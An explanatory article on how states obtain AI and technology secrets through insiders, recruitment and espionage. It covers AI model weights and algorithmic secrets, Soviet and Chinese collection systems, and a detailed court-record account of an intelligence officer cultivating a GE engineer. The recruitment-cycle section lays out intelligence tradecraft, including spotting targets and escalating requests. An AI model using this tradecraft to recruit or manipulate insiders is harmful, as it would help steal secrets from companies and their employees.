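# How states use economic espionage, insiders and human tradecraft to obtain AI and technology secrets

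## What economic espionage is and which AI secrets are worth taking

Economic espionage means taking trade secrets or other protected technology for the benefit of a foreign state. States do this by breaking into computers and by the older method of using people, such as employees, academics, consultants and business partners. Artificial intelligence is now among the targets. On 20 May 2026 German investigators arrested a married couple in Munich, both German citizens, on suspicion of working for a Chinese intelligence service. Prosecutors say the couple built up contacts with professors of aerospace, computing and AI, posing among other things as translators and as employees of a car-parts supplier, as Hallam reported in *German authorities arrest 2 on China espionage allegations* (2026). Some of the scientists went to China to give paid lectures to what they thought was a civilian audience,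 but prosecutors allege that the listeners came from state-run weapons companies. These are allegations made at an arrest, and Beijing has repeatedly denied accusations of espionage, as Reuters noted in *Germany arrests married couple on suspicion of spying for China* (2026).

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Human intelligence is information obtained through people rather than through intercepted signals or computer intrusion. Information from a lecture counts if an intelligence service arranged the audience. An intelligence officer is an employee of such a service who finds and directs sources. A source is anyone who gives the service information or access, knowingly or not, so if the prosecutors are right, the lecturers were sources without realising it. It is less clear whether the couple were officers or go-betweens, since "working for" a service can mean either.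 Tradecraft means an intelligence service's working methods. One of these is cover, which hides a person's link to the service, and the couple's alleged false jobs are an example.

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge. In *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* (2026), the country's security service, NZSIS, also counts people who used to have such access, which is sensible for knowledge because people keep it when they leave. An engineer who copies files to start a company, with no foreign service involved, is an insider but not a source.

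That engineer's act would be industrial espionage, the taking of trade secrets for a firm, if it served a rival company rather than a state. Economic espionage can involve the same file and the same method, but it differs in who benefits. Outsiders often cannot see who that is, and prosecutors have to prove it separately from the theft. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study that covers algorithms and source code, gives the usual three conditions for a trade secret: the information must not be generally known or readily discoverable by a competitor, it must have economic value because it is not publicly known, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

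### From lawful to unlawful acquisition

A state can get a great deal of foreign technology legally. Its scientists can read journals and conference papers. Its companies and universities can hire experts, license a technology, or buy a share of the firm that owns it, subject to any export controls and investment screening. Toner (2026), who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* against basing policy on the idea that China's progress in AI rests on theft alone. Toner said Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

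A lawful technology deal can still end badly for the seller. In McCallum and Wray's *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads* (2022), Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, described the case of Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm. In 2017 it agreed to three technology transfers with a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace, which paid £3 million in the first of them for quality control procedures and training courses. Smith's Harlow then shared more of its intellectual property, Futures abandoned the deal, and the British firm went into administration in 2020. McCallum used the case to show that clandestine methods are not always necessary to obtain technology. He did not say whether Futures broke the contract or merely walked away from it, a distinction that would matter in court.

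A foreign sponsor may fund university research openly or hide who is paying. In September 2026, MI5 warned that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects funded by a Chinese institute acting on behalf of China's state security service, as AsiaOne reported in *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

Breaches of contract come next. An employee may do undeclared consulting for a competitor, or a customer may use a product in a way its terms forbid. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, falls in this category when a rival does it to a commercial model. Toner told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat such use as a violation of their terms of service. The next category is theft proper, whether by copying files at work or by intrusion from outside.

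In the most extreme cases, an intelligence service recruits someone. McCallum and Wray give the example of a British aviation expert who answered an online approach, went through what looked like a hiring process and travelled to China twice. The company, which was run by Chinese intelligence officers, then asked for detailed technical information on military aircraft and paid for it.

Many real cases fall between these points because legitimate activity and espionage can involve the same visible act. Academics commonly give paid lectures abroad, and in the Munich case the professors could have behaved properly while their hosts did not. Researchers also commonly change jobs. A researcher is free to take skill and experience to a new employer but not the old employer's secrets, and a single remark about how best to train a model could be either. States may also use several channels at once.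 NZSIS describes states that approach a company through a front business while trying to break into its network.

It can be just as hard to tell who benefits. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, but that duty is no evidence that an agency asked for help in a given case. Tromblay (2025) therefore goes too far in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which cites the law and concludes that one can assume any expertise or technology given to a Chinese entity will strengthen the country militarily. The security services take a narrower view. McCallum said that the presence of almost 150,000 Chinese students in British universities was, in almost all cases, good for both sides, and NZSIS tells New Zealand organisations that the risk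 should not stop them doing business with entities in China.

### The AI secrets and the forms they take

The most valuable single object in an AI company is the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. For a leading model the file probably runs to several terabytes, by Toner's estimate, which makes removing it difficult but possible. Three terabytes would take nearly three days to leave a building at 100 megabits per second, though they also fit on a portable drive. The developer holds the weights on its own or rented servers, and can concentrate them in a few well-guarded places. A thief who gets the file has the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took, and can modify the model at will. (Some companies publish their weights, and those are no secret at all.)

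Stolen model weights lose value quickly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, it would halve three times in two years, so a rival that kept up with the field's methods could match a model that cost $100 million in computing to train for about $12.5 million two years later. The stolen weights would still work as well as before, but they would save the thief less over time and fall further behind the leading models. Toner's list of leading models in April 2026, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was out of date before the year ended.

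Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods behind those falling costs: a model's design, the sequence of steps in its training, practical tips, and ideas nobody has tried yet. Unlike a terabyte file, such a secret may be only a sentence or two long, Toner notes, and researchers often carry these secrets in their heads from one employer to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find them spread across code, documents, message channels and the memories of staff, so a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information of this kind. A model's stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced it.

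An algorithmic secret lasts until someone else finds or publishes the same method. The eight-month figure suggests that a private method that halves the computing needed for training is worth roughly eight months of the field's average progress. Such secrets may now last longer because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes, commercial interests increasingly keep them unpublished. The paper also judges that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting weights. A foreign laboratory that could once have read about a method in a conference paper may now have to get it from a new hire or a leak.

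Training data consists of files, often enormous, containing trillions of words scraped from the internet, examples written by experts, human rankings of a model's answers, and text generated by other models. The scraped part is hardly secret, since others can scrape it too. The curated part costs more to replace and probably keeps its value longer, until better models can produce similar material. Suppliers also hold training data. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies leading American developers, and Toner says much of it could probably be used to train advanced models.

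Chip designs are also files, held by the companies that design the chips and in part by their manufacturers and software suppliers. Much of what Linwei Ding, then a Google employee, took from the company in 2022 and 2023 concerned its own AI chips. A US jury convicted him in January 2026. A design stays useful for roughly as long as its generation of chips remains competitive, perhaps a few years. Unlike weights, it is of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates most of those. Data-centre designs are drawings and specifications for power, cooling and networks. Contractors and equipment suppliers need copies, so many people outside the AI company hold them. Cooling and power layouts probably go out of date more slowly than models do, because the buildings stand for years.

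A chip manufacturer can write down temperatures, materials and machine settings, but getting a high share of working chips from a faulty production line also depends on its engineers' skill. Machine makers and materials suppliers each hold part of the knowledge too. This knowledge can stay valuable for many years because factories keep running older processes long after newer ones appear, and it may outlast the company that developed it. In September 2026 Belgian prosecutors detained a former researcher in an inquiry into alleged Chinese espionage at a bankrupt chipmaker, according to Euronews' *Former researcher detained in Belgium accused of spying for China* (2026).

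Business and release plans lose their value soonest. Executives, launch staff and some partners and investors know which model a company will launch, when and at what price, but that information is worth little to a rival after the announcement. Plans for buying chips or building data centres stay valuable for longer. Both kinds of plan are kept in slides and spreadsheets, but people also discuss them in meetings, where they can be recorded. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with eavesdropping, by using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The employee's nationality is not evidence that a state was behind it.

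### Written and tacit knowledge

These differences in form reflect a distinction between written and tacit knowledge, which determines how a secret can be taken. Written knowledge is anything that a document or file can hold, and a copy is as good as the original. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice, which is hard to write down and therefore hard to steal as a document.

Tromblay retells an example from the journalist John Fialka. After China opened to the United States in 1979, it demanded technology from the McDonnell aircraft company as a condition of doing business, along with the right to build increasingly large pieces of the aircraft in Chinese factories. Workers there started making nose cones and fuselages for airliners, and later Chinese fighters had better-made fuselages and aluminium skins. The airliner work is a plausible explanation for the improvement, though the sequence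 of events does not prove it. A stolen blueprint would have shown the shape of a fuselage panel, but workers learn to form and join the metal by doing it, with someone there to correct their mistakes. Futures Aerospace's purchase from Smith's Harlow included both written procedures and training courses.

A hacker or a disloyal employee with a memory stick can take weights, data or a chip design. The skill of running a chip factory is tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words, so a state has to acquire it through hiring, joint production, long visits or long-term consultancy, many of which are lawful. Some algorithmic secrets fit in one sentence, and a researcher can give them away in conversation even if nobody has written them down. Knowing why a large training run has started to fail, and what to change, is closer to a tacit skill, so a state that wants that knowledge needs the researcher,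 or a good deal of the researcher's time.

### The steps of the process

Putting any of these secrets to use takes four steps: choosing a target, gaining access, taking the material, and absorbing it, which means turning it into technology the acquirer can use. In the Munich case, the alleged targets were professors in particular fields, false jobs and lecture invitations gave access to them, and the material was taken by listening. The fourth step depends on whether engineers at the weapons companies could build anything from what they heard, which can't be determined from an arrest warrant.

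The hardest step depends on the secret. For model weights, it is gaining access and removing them; a buyer with enough computing power can then run the model almost immediately. An algorithmic trick may be easy to remove but still need weeks of experiments before it works in another company's system. A stolen chip design can pass through the first three steps easily and still go unused because no factory is available to make the chip.

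## How states choose targets and who does the collecting

A state that wants foreign technology has to decide what to collect and who should collect it. It can make both decisions centrally, with one office that gathers requests from engineers, ranks them and assigns them to particular services. It can also publish its goals, offer money and jobs to those who help meet them, and let companies, universities, local officials and individuals compete to supply the technology. The best-documented centralised system was the Soviet Union's. China relies more on published goals and rewards, although its intelligence services also give orders.

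### The Soviet requirements system

The Soviet process began with weapons designers. Officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, so designers knew where they were behind. Design bureaus in 12 industries then asked for the documents or equipment that would help. Their requests went to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), whose members included the heads of the main defence industries. The VPK ranked each request by how badly one weapons programme needed it and how many others could use it, according to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*.

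Accepted requests became formal requirements, each with a budget and one or more collectors. The fullest public description is in the US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry requested technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, dated no earlier than 1974. The entry listed the KGB as collector and IBM as the source. Another requirement, for the memory of a cruise missile's onboard computer, came from three ministries and received the highest priority. The VPK allocated more than 1.25 million roubles, or over $3.5 million, for an American torpedo. Some entries listed the people who had the material. The whole fund came to about half a billion roubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

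The VPK divided this work among the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, at least four other Soviet bodies and the East European services. The KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad in units called Line X, usually under cover as science attachés or trade officials, and most had scientific training. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology among other duties. The GRU probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several important ministries.

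The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) explains that the State Committee for Science and Technology handled scientific agreements and legal purchases, and asked the intelligence services to step in when open methods failed. Scientists also collected information. A Soviet mathematician recalled that usually only those who agreed to help the KGB could travel abroad, and that KGB experts questioned them on their return, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997). The VPK identified at least 35 conferences as possible sources of specific data, and the number of American universities on its lists grew from about 20 to more than 60.

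The ministries assessed the material when it arrived in Moscow. Each year the VPK reported how many requirements the collectors had met and how many roubles this had saved, so a collector's failure could be measured.

### What the Farewell papers revealed

Western governments learned how this system worked largely from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the material that Line X officers sent home. From the spring of 1981 he passed about 4,000 pages to French counterintelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. *Duping the Soviets*, an account by Weiss, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, says the papers named more than 200 Line X officers and contained more than 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. The papers also covered the programme's unmet goals, which showed Western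 governments what the Soviet Union still lacked.

Published figures for the system's success differ. Weiss says Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that all the collectors together met about a third of requirements, wholly or partly, in a given year. The figures cover different collectors and may also cover different periods. If collectors met a third of the open requirements each year and kept the rest on the list, they would meet about 70 per cent of any year's requirements within three years.

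Neither figure measures the material's value. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements, but Soviet officials rated only 5 to 10 per cent of these as most significant for military research. The Soviet and East European intelligence services supplied about 90 per cent of these most significant items, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of everything collected. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, though companies or governments restricted some of them, so even the intelligence services must have collected many unclassified papers. The estimates of money saved came from Soviet managers, who tended to inflate them, and the FBI concluded at the time that people in Washington were overstating the losses.

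Vetrov's case showed that one well-placed employee can give away every request, officer and result that a centrally directed system records. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Weiss says Line X's European operations collapsed.

### The disputed sabotage story

Weiss also says that in January 1982 he suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply Line X with products on Line X's list after altering them to fail later. By his account, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did so, and altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

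In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, another former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, gave a more dramatic version, in which sabotaged control software caused a vast explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, treats this as fact, but the evidence is poor. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells the story but says that the Archive's researchers found no government documents about the explosion and relied largely on Reed. Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion. The accounts also differ on the date, with Reed apparently placing the explosion in the summer and the Archive placing it around Halloween.

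Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region in 1982, called Reed's account "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered only an explosion in April of that year. A government commission blamed it on bad construction, finding that a pipe without proper weights had risen out of a marsh and snapped as it cooled. A former KGB officer has reason to deny that the CIA fooled his service. But technology experts have also doubted that anyone could have hidden such code in the simple software of 1982, as Inside Story noted in a review of a book on cyber war. The CIA probably did pass on some altered technology, since a participant describes the plan in detail, but there is no good reason to believe that it blew up the pipeline.

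### Chinese plans and rewards

China announces many of its technology priorities. The 863 Program of 1986 supported computing and other advanced fields, and a 2006 science plan aimed to increase the country's own capacity for innovation. Made in China 2025, launched in 2015, named ten high-value sectors, including new information technology, robotics, aerospace and biotechnology.

Under these plans, a ministry or province funds a favoured field and companies and universities compete for the money, without a list like the VPK's. An engineer abroad can see that expertise in that field may bring a grant, a well-paid post or investment in a new company, and talent programmes make such offers explicit. Most people who respond do so lawfully, with their own skills. Someone who also brings an employer's files may be acting on the same incentive, without ever having met an intelligence officer.

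Tromblay treats the plans as a guide to what China will try to steal, and they are somewhat useful for that. But Made in China 2025 covers so much of advanced industry that almost any stolen technology would fit one of its sectors, so a match between a theft and the plan is weak evidence that the state ordered it. Other governments publish industrial strategies too. Showing that a state directed a theft requires other evidence, such as instructions, payments or contact with an intelligence officer.

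### The Chinese services

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has provincial departments and municipal bureaus that run their own foreign operations. Tromblay links the Jiangsu department to the targeting of American aerospace technology. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the Hainan department of taking part in a hacking campaign from 2011 to 2018. They allege that university staff helped find hackers, as well as linguists who could read the stolen material. In another case, prosecutors allege that an employee of a Shanghai technology company took hacking instructions from the city's state security bureau.

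Because several offices collect at once in the Chinese system, a failure in one province need not expose the rest. That would make the system harder to dismantle than Line X. It may also be more wasteful, since two offices could pursue the same company without knowing it.

China's military intelligence services run their own collection. Tromblay describes the army's Second Department as handling human sources and its Third Department as handling cyber espionage, but a military reorganisation broke up that arrangement around 2016. NZSIS reports that the military services still recruit, increasingly using professional networking and job sites to approach current and former New Zealand officials.

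The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) adds the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, to the list of managing organisations. It cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that the three organisations have about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That figure is a poor measure of spying abroad, since Chinese security agencies devote much of their effort to China's own population. The institute in MI5's warning about British academics would be another kind of collector, a research funder working for state security.

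Beijing rejects such accounts. When MI5 said in 2023 that Chinese-linked actors had approached around 20,000 people in Britain online, the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", as Padovan reports in *China's increasingly effective spy tactics raise alarm in the West*.

### The National Intelligence Law and party cells

China's National Intelligence Law, adopted on 27 June 2017, is central to the argument over whether private Chinese companies are arms of the state. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted places, question people and collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*.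 Under the law, intelligence work extends to protecting economic prosperity and development, so a request for a foreign company's technology could fall within it.

Some critics read more into the law than its text contains. A Canadian member of parliament said it compels Chinese nationals "at home and abroad" to collaborate, according to openparliament.ca. In the passages the MP quoted, Article 10 refers to work abroad by the intelligence agencies, and Article 7 does not mention citizens overseas. NZSIS makes the narrower claim that Chinese law can compel any person or organisation in China.

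Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argues that people often misunderstand Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law and that Western fears of party influence over companies are "overblown". The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) quotes Gu and disagrees. Article 8 gives Gu's view some support, since it requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In March 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that the government had not asked companies to spy on other countries and never would.

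The dispute is mainly about what would happen to a company that refused. The law allows the authorities to detain or prosecute anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work but, as WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* points out, it does not specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction. A company could rely on Article 8 only if a court was willing to enforce it against a security service, and Chinese courts answer to the same party as the services. Two men accused in the United States of gathering information about the Navy for the Ministry of State Security said after their arrest that they could not refuse the ministry, according to The Korea Daily. Defendants have an obvious reason to say this, though it may still be true.

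Communist Party cells give the state a quieter form of influence. Tromblay writes that cells take part in appointments and management decisions, and that any company employing more than three party members must set one up, a rule officials enforced lightly until Xi Jinping came to power. When the American engine maker Cummins tried to appoint a new manager at one of its Chinese businesses, the party vetoed the choice. Cummins's partner in that business was the state-owned Dongfeng Motor Group, so the case is weak evidence about private firms. It shows that the party can control who runs a business, which would make it easier to place a cooperative manager, but nobody has suggested that the cell passed on Cummins's secrets.

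A foreign company choosing a Chinese partner can reasonably assume that the partner would find it hard to refuse a request from an intelligence agency. Such requests may be rare, though, because most companies have little that a spy would want, and a state's exporters would lose customers if it used them too freely.

### How other states collect

Countries under sanctions often look for things they cannot buy. NZSIS describes a Russian state-owned organisation that hid its government links when it tried to obtain specialised components from the overseas subsidiary of a New Zealand company. Russia also runs human sources in the traditional way. In 2021 a Swedish court sentenced a consultant who had worked for Volvo Cars and the truck maker Scania to three years in prison for selling company information to a Russian diplomat. Prosecutors identified the diplomat as an intelligence officer.

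Mozaffar Khazaee, who had worked for American jet-engine makers, seems to have been drawn more by rewards. He tried to ship documents on fighter engines to Iran while seeking posts at Iranian universities, and in 2015 a US court sentenced him to about eight years in prison for breaking export law. North Korea has sent its own officials to collect secrets. In 2012 a Ukrainian court imprisoned two employees of a North Korean trade mission for trying to photograph secret papers on missile technology. North Korea hardly requires a published plan to make its needs known, because they are so narrow.

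The best-known Gulf cases are not economic espionage in the strict sense, but in both, a rich state paid technology workers to get what it wanted. The United Arab Emirates hired former American intelligence personnel through a local company for their hacking skills, and in 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges. Saudi Arabia's source at Twitter, whom an American jury convicted in 2022, had looked up private data about the kingdom's critics.

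US allies have also collected secrets in the United States. A small scientific bureau in Israel's defence ministry ran Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst arrested in 1985, who supplied classified military intelligence. Israel called the operation unauthorised and closed the bureau. The case of Recon Optical, an Illinois camera maker, was closer to economic espionage. Israeli air force officers working at its plant took technical documents in 1986, and arbitrators later ordered Israel to pay the company $3 million. Pierre Marion, who led France's foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, later acknowledged setting up a unit to obtain secrets from foreign companies, including American ones.

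These cases come from different decades and mostly from countries that were looking for spies, so they cannot be used to rank the states by activity. NZSIS says China is the only country it has detected spying on New Zealand at scale, but that finding covers one small country and only the spying NZSIS detected.

### The American distinction

The United States also spies on foreign companies, but says it does so for different reasons. A 2014 presidential directive allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. It banned collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage, and a 2022 executive order kept that ban. Under this policy, an intelligence agency may examine a foreign firm's technology to learn about a weapon or a threat to networks, but may not pass the design to an American competitor.

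Other governments have long doubted that the United States keeps to this distinction. In 1995 France asked several Americans to leave, accusing them of economic espionage for the CIA. A European Parliament inquiry in 2001 repeated press claims that the National Security Agency had intercepted Airbus's communications about a Saudi aircraft order, which American manufacturers then won. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, admitted in 2000 that the agency spied on European companies to catch them paying bribes. He said the CIA told the governments concerned, not the competing American firms. Even if that is true, an American firm could win a contract because of intelligence it never received.

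Huawei is the hardest example for the American position. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed in 2014 that the agency had broken into Huawei's network, and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had obtained source code for some products. US officials said they did not give such material to American companies. If that is true, the operation followed the US rule, but Huawei still lost control of its secrets. The distinction also suits a country whose leading technology companies are privately owned and already ahead. A government that owns its main aerospace firms and considers economic development part of national security has less reason to accept it.

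China did accept part of it in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found that network break-ins by Chinese-backed groups fell from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. But the decline had started before the agreement, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become harder to detect. Tromblay calls the deal naive, citing later US indictments for state-sponsored hacking. The deal also covered only theft by computer, so neither government promised to stop recruiting the other's engineers.

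## How an outsider recruits a person with access

An intelligence officer who wants a company's technology but cannot enter its buildings or networks has to recruit somebody who can. Intelligence services follow a fairly standard sequence, which officers call the recruitment cycle. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, Burkett divides the cycle into six steps: spotting people who might have what the service needs, assessing them, developing a relationship, asking for their help, directing their work, and passing them to another officer or ending the contact.

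James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, described the same cycle to a jury in Cincinnati in 2021. He was testifying for the prosecution against Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu department of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), who had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from the American company GE Aviation. The case concerned aircraft rather than AI, but it is probably the fullest public record of how such an approach unfolds. The engineer Xu was cultivating cooperated with the FBI for the last five months of the approach, and investigators recovered documents and messages from Xu's phones. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeal court's opinion, sets out much of this evidence.

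### Finding and judging a target

Spotting starts with a need for particular information. Xu was responsible for procuring foreign aviation technology. Before each foreign expert's visit, he discussed what information to seek with Chinese engineers from state-owned aviation companies or Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA). The same engineers met the visitor, then judged the value of what they had learned and suggested follow-up requests. The VPK did similar work on a much larger scale, for the whole Soviet Union.

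Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited experts from Honeywell, Boeing, the French engine maker Safran and other companies. He generally chose people with connections to China. Someone with relatives there already has a reason to travel and is less likely to be surprised by an invitation from a Chinese university. Engineers of Chinese origin are therefore approached disproportionately often, though such ties are not evidence of disloyalty.

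Xu also used one source to research others. He gave Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, at least nine names, and Ji sent back background reports on them, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. People researched this way would normally not notice it.

The first sign the GE engineer saw was a LinkedIn message in March 2017 from Chen Feng, who claimed to head NUAA's international exchange office and invited him to give a talk. The engineer specialised in composite fan blades, part of a fan module that the Justice Department says no other company has managed to duplicate. An approach can easily fail at this point, because the service may have misjudged what the target can access, or the target may ignore the message or forward it to the employer's security staff. The engineer accepted without telling GE, and planned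 to visit his family on the same trip.

Assessing means finding out whether the person really has access, and what might motivate or deter them. To the target it looks like ordinary professional curiosity. Chen suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as a subject. The engineer agreed, but warned that an agreement with GE restricted him from discussing work he had done or sharing the company's proprietary information. An honest academic host would have accepted that limit, but an intelligence officer could learn from the warning that the engineer held protected knowledge and worried about the rules.

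He was less careful in practice. WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, reported that on 25 May 2017 he loaded five GE documents onto his personal laptop and then drove to Detroit to catch a flight to China. The documents were training materials that required an export licence under American law, and GE had not authorised the download. Chen and Xu could hardly have known that he would do this. Officers at this stage see only what a target shows them, so they can mistake a boastful person for a well-placed one, or dismiss a cautious person who would have helped.

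### The visit to China

After spotting and assessing a target, the officer builds a relationship that makes later requests seem natural. In China, Chen introduced Xu to the engineer as "Qu Hui" from the Jiangsu Provincial Association for Science and Technology. After the talk, Chen gave the engineer $3,500 for travel and the presentation, which the engineer understood to come from Xu. Xu told him he was welcome to come back and speak again.

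The engineer had little reason to object to a paid lecture or to meeting an official from a science association. The false name was the clearest sign of espionage, but he had no easy way to detect it. He could have noticed that a second organisation had appeared, with an interest in his work that the invitation had not mentioned.

Development is slow and often produces nothing, since a guest who enjoys the dinner may still stop answering messages afterward. It also leaves traces, such as flights, payments and emails. The FBI began investigating the engineer's trip and interviewed him in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate and later signed an agreement that prosecutors would not charge him.

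From that date, the FBI controlled the engineer's side of the conversation. The Justice Department describes FBI agents posing as the engineer in messages to Xu, while Davis describes the engineer contacting Xu himself at the FBI's direction. Xu's later requests are good evidence of what he wanted, but the replies don't show what an engineer acting freely would have done, and it is impossible to know whether Xu would have got the fan-blade designs if the FBI had not intervened.

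### The requests and the meeting in Belgium

Xu's requests to the engineer grew over time, and Davis's account describes no moment when Xu revealed who he worked for and asked him to spy. In January 2018 Xu asked for information on "system specification, design process". With GE's help, the FBI had a two-page company document sent to him, with a label that warned about disclosing proprietary information. Despite the warning, the next month he asked for the file directory of the engineer's work computer, which would list every file on it.

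Burkett mentions a traditional first request, the internal telephone directory. Few people would think of it as secret, but it is not public, and someone who has handed it over finds the next request harder to refuse. To the target, each request seems only slightly larger than the last. Xu's version, a list of files, would also show him exactly what to ask for.

Asking for secrets is also dangerous for the officer. Before that, a suspicious target can report only something like a well-paid lecture, but a request for design documents is specific and can become evidence. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, advised its recruiters to sound people out with half-suggestions and to leave themselves a way to back out if the answer was no. Vague requests from a new professional contact may therefore be deliberate, and a target who asks plainly who wants the information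 and why puts the officer in a difficult position.

Once a source is helping, the officer tells them what to collect, how to communicate and where to meet. Xu warned the engineer not to use his GE email address for sensitive material. After receiving the directory, he telephoned and asked for files from it. He wanted the engineer to bring his work computer to Europe and to copy the files to a portable drive before leaving. He remarked that earlier files had contained "pretty good stuff". He proposed meeting in a coffee shop so that other GE employees would not see them. Olson told the jury that the relationship was "moving into the producing stage". These precautions would make no sense for an academic exchange, and Davis used them to reject Xu's defence that he wanted only openly available information.

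The engineer told Xu that GE needed him in Europe that spring and that he could not travel to China. Xu agreed to go to Europe instead, and travelled as an employee of a technology information centre in Nanjing. The engineer then insisted on meeting in Belgium. On 1 April 2018 Belgian police, acting on an FBI request, arrested Xu and a colleague, Xu Heng. Xu had blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Investigators also recovered photographs of the engineer and his family, and a photograph of a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

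An officer relies on a source to say truthfully where the source is going and who else knows about their contact. Xu had no reliable way to find out that the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and the FBI used that to draw Xu out of China, where it could not have reached him.

Ji, the student in Chicago, made a similar mistake as a recruit. Xu had registered him as an overseas agent in January 2014, and Ji received training in how to speak to FBI agents if they came to his school. In 2016 he joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with needed skills, planning to gain citizenship and then a top-secret clearance. He later offered, without prompting, to photograph aircraft carriers for the MSS while speaking to an undercover FBI agent.

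### How the case ended

An intelligence service usually ends an officer's relationship with a source by passing the source to a new officer or letting contact lapse. A source who trusted one officer may not trust the next, and a source the service has dropped still knows the officer's face, questions and methods.

Xu's arrest ended the operation instead. Soon afterwards somebody remotely wiped one of the four phones that police had taken from the two men. Belgium extradited Xu, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer to stand trial in the United States after extradition. On 5 November 2021 the jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. A year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years. To set the sentence, the judge had to estimate the loss Xu intended to cause, and put it at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese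 rival would have taken 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2024.

Xu served less than seven years. In November 2024 President Biden commuted his sentence to time served, on condition that he leave the country and not return, but left the conviction standing (Biden, 2024, *Executive Grant of Clemency*). A National Security Council official confirmed that the commutation was part of a deal that freed Ji and three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. Beijing announced the return of at least three unnamed citizens who it said had been held for "political purposes", the Associated Press (2024) reported. By then the engineer had lost his job at GE.

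### Why people agree

American officers use the acronym MICE for the four motives usually given for spying: money, ideology, coercion and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

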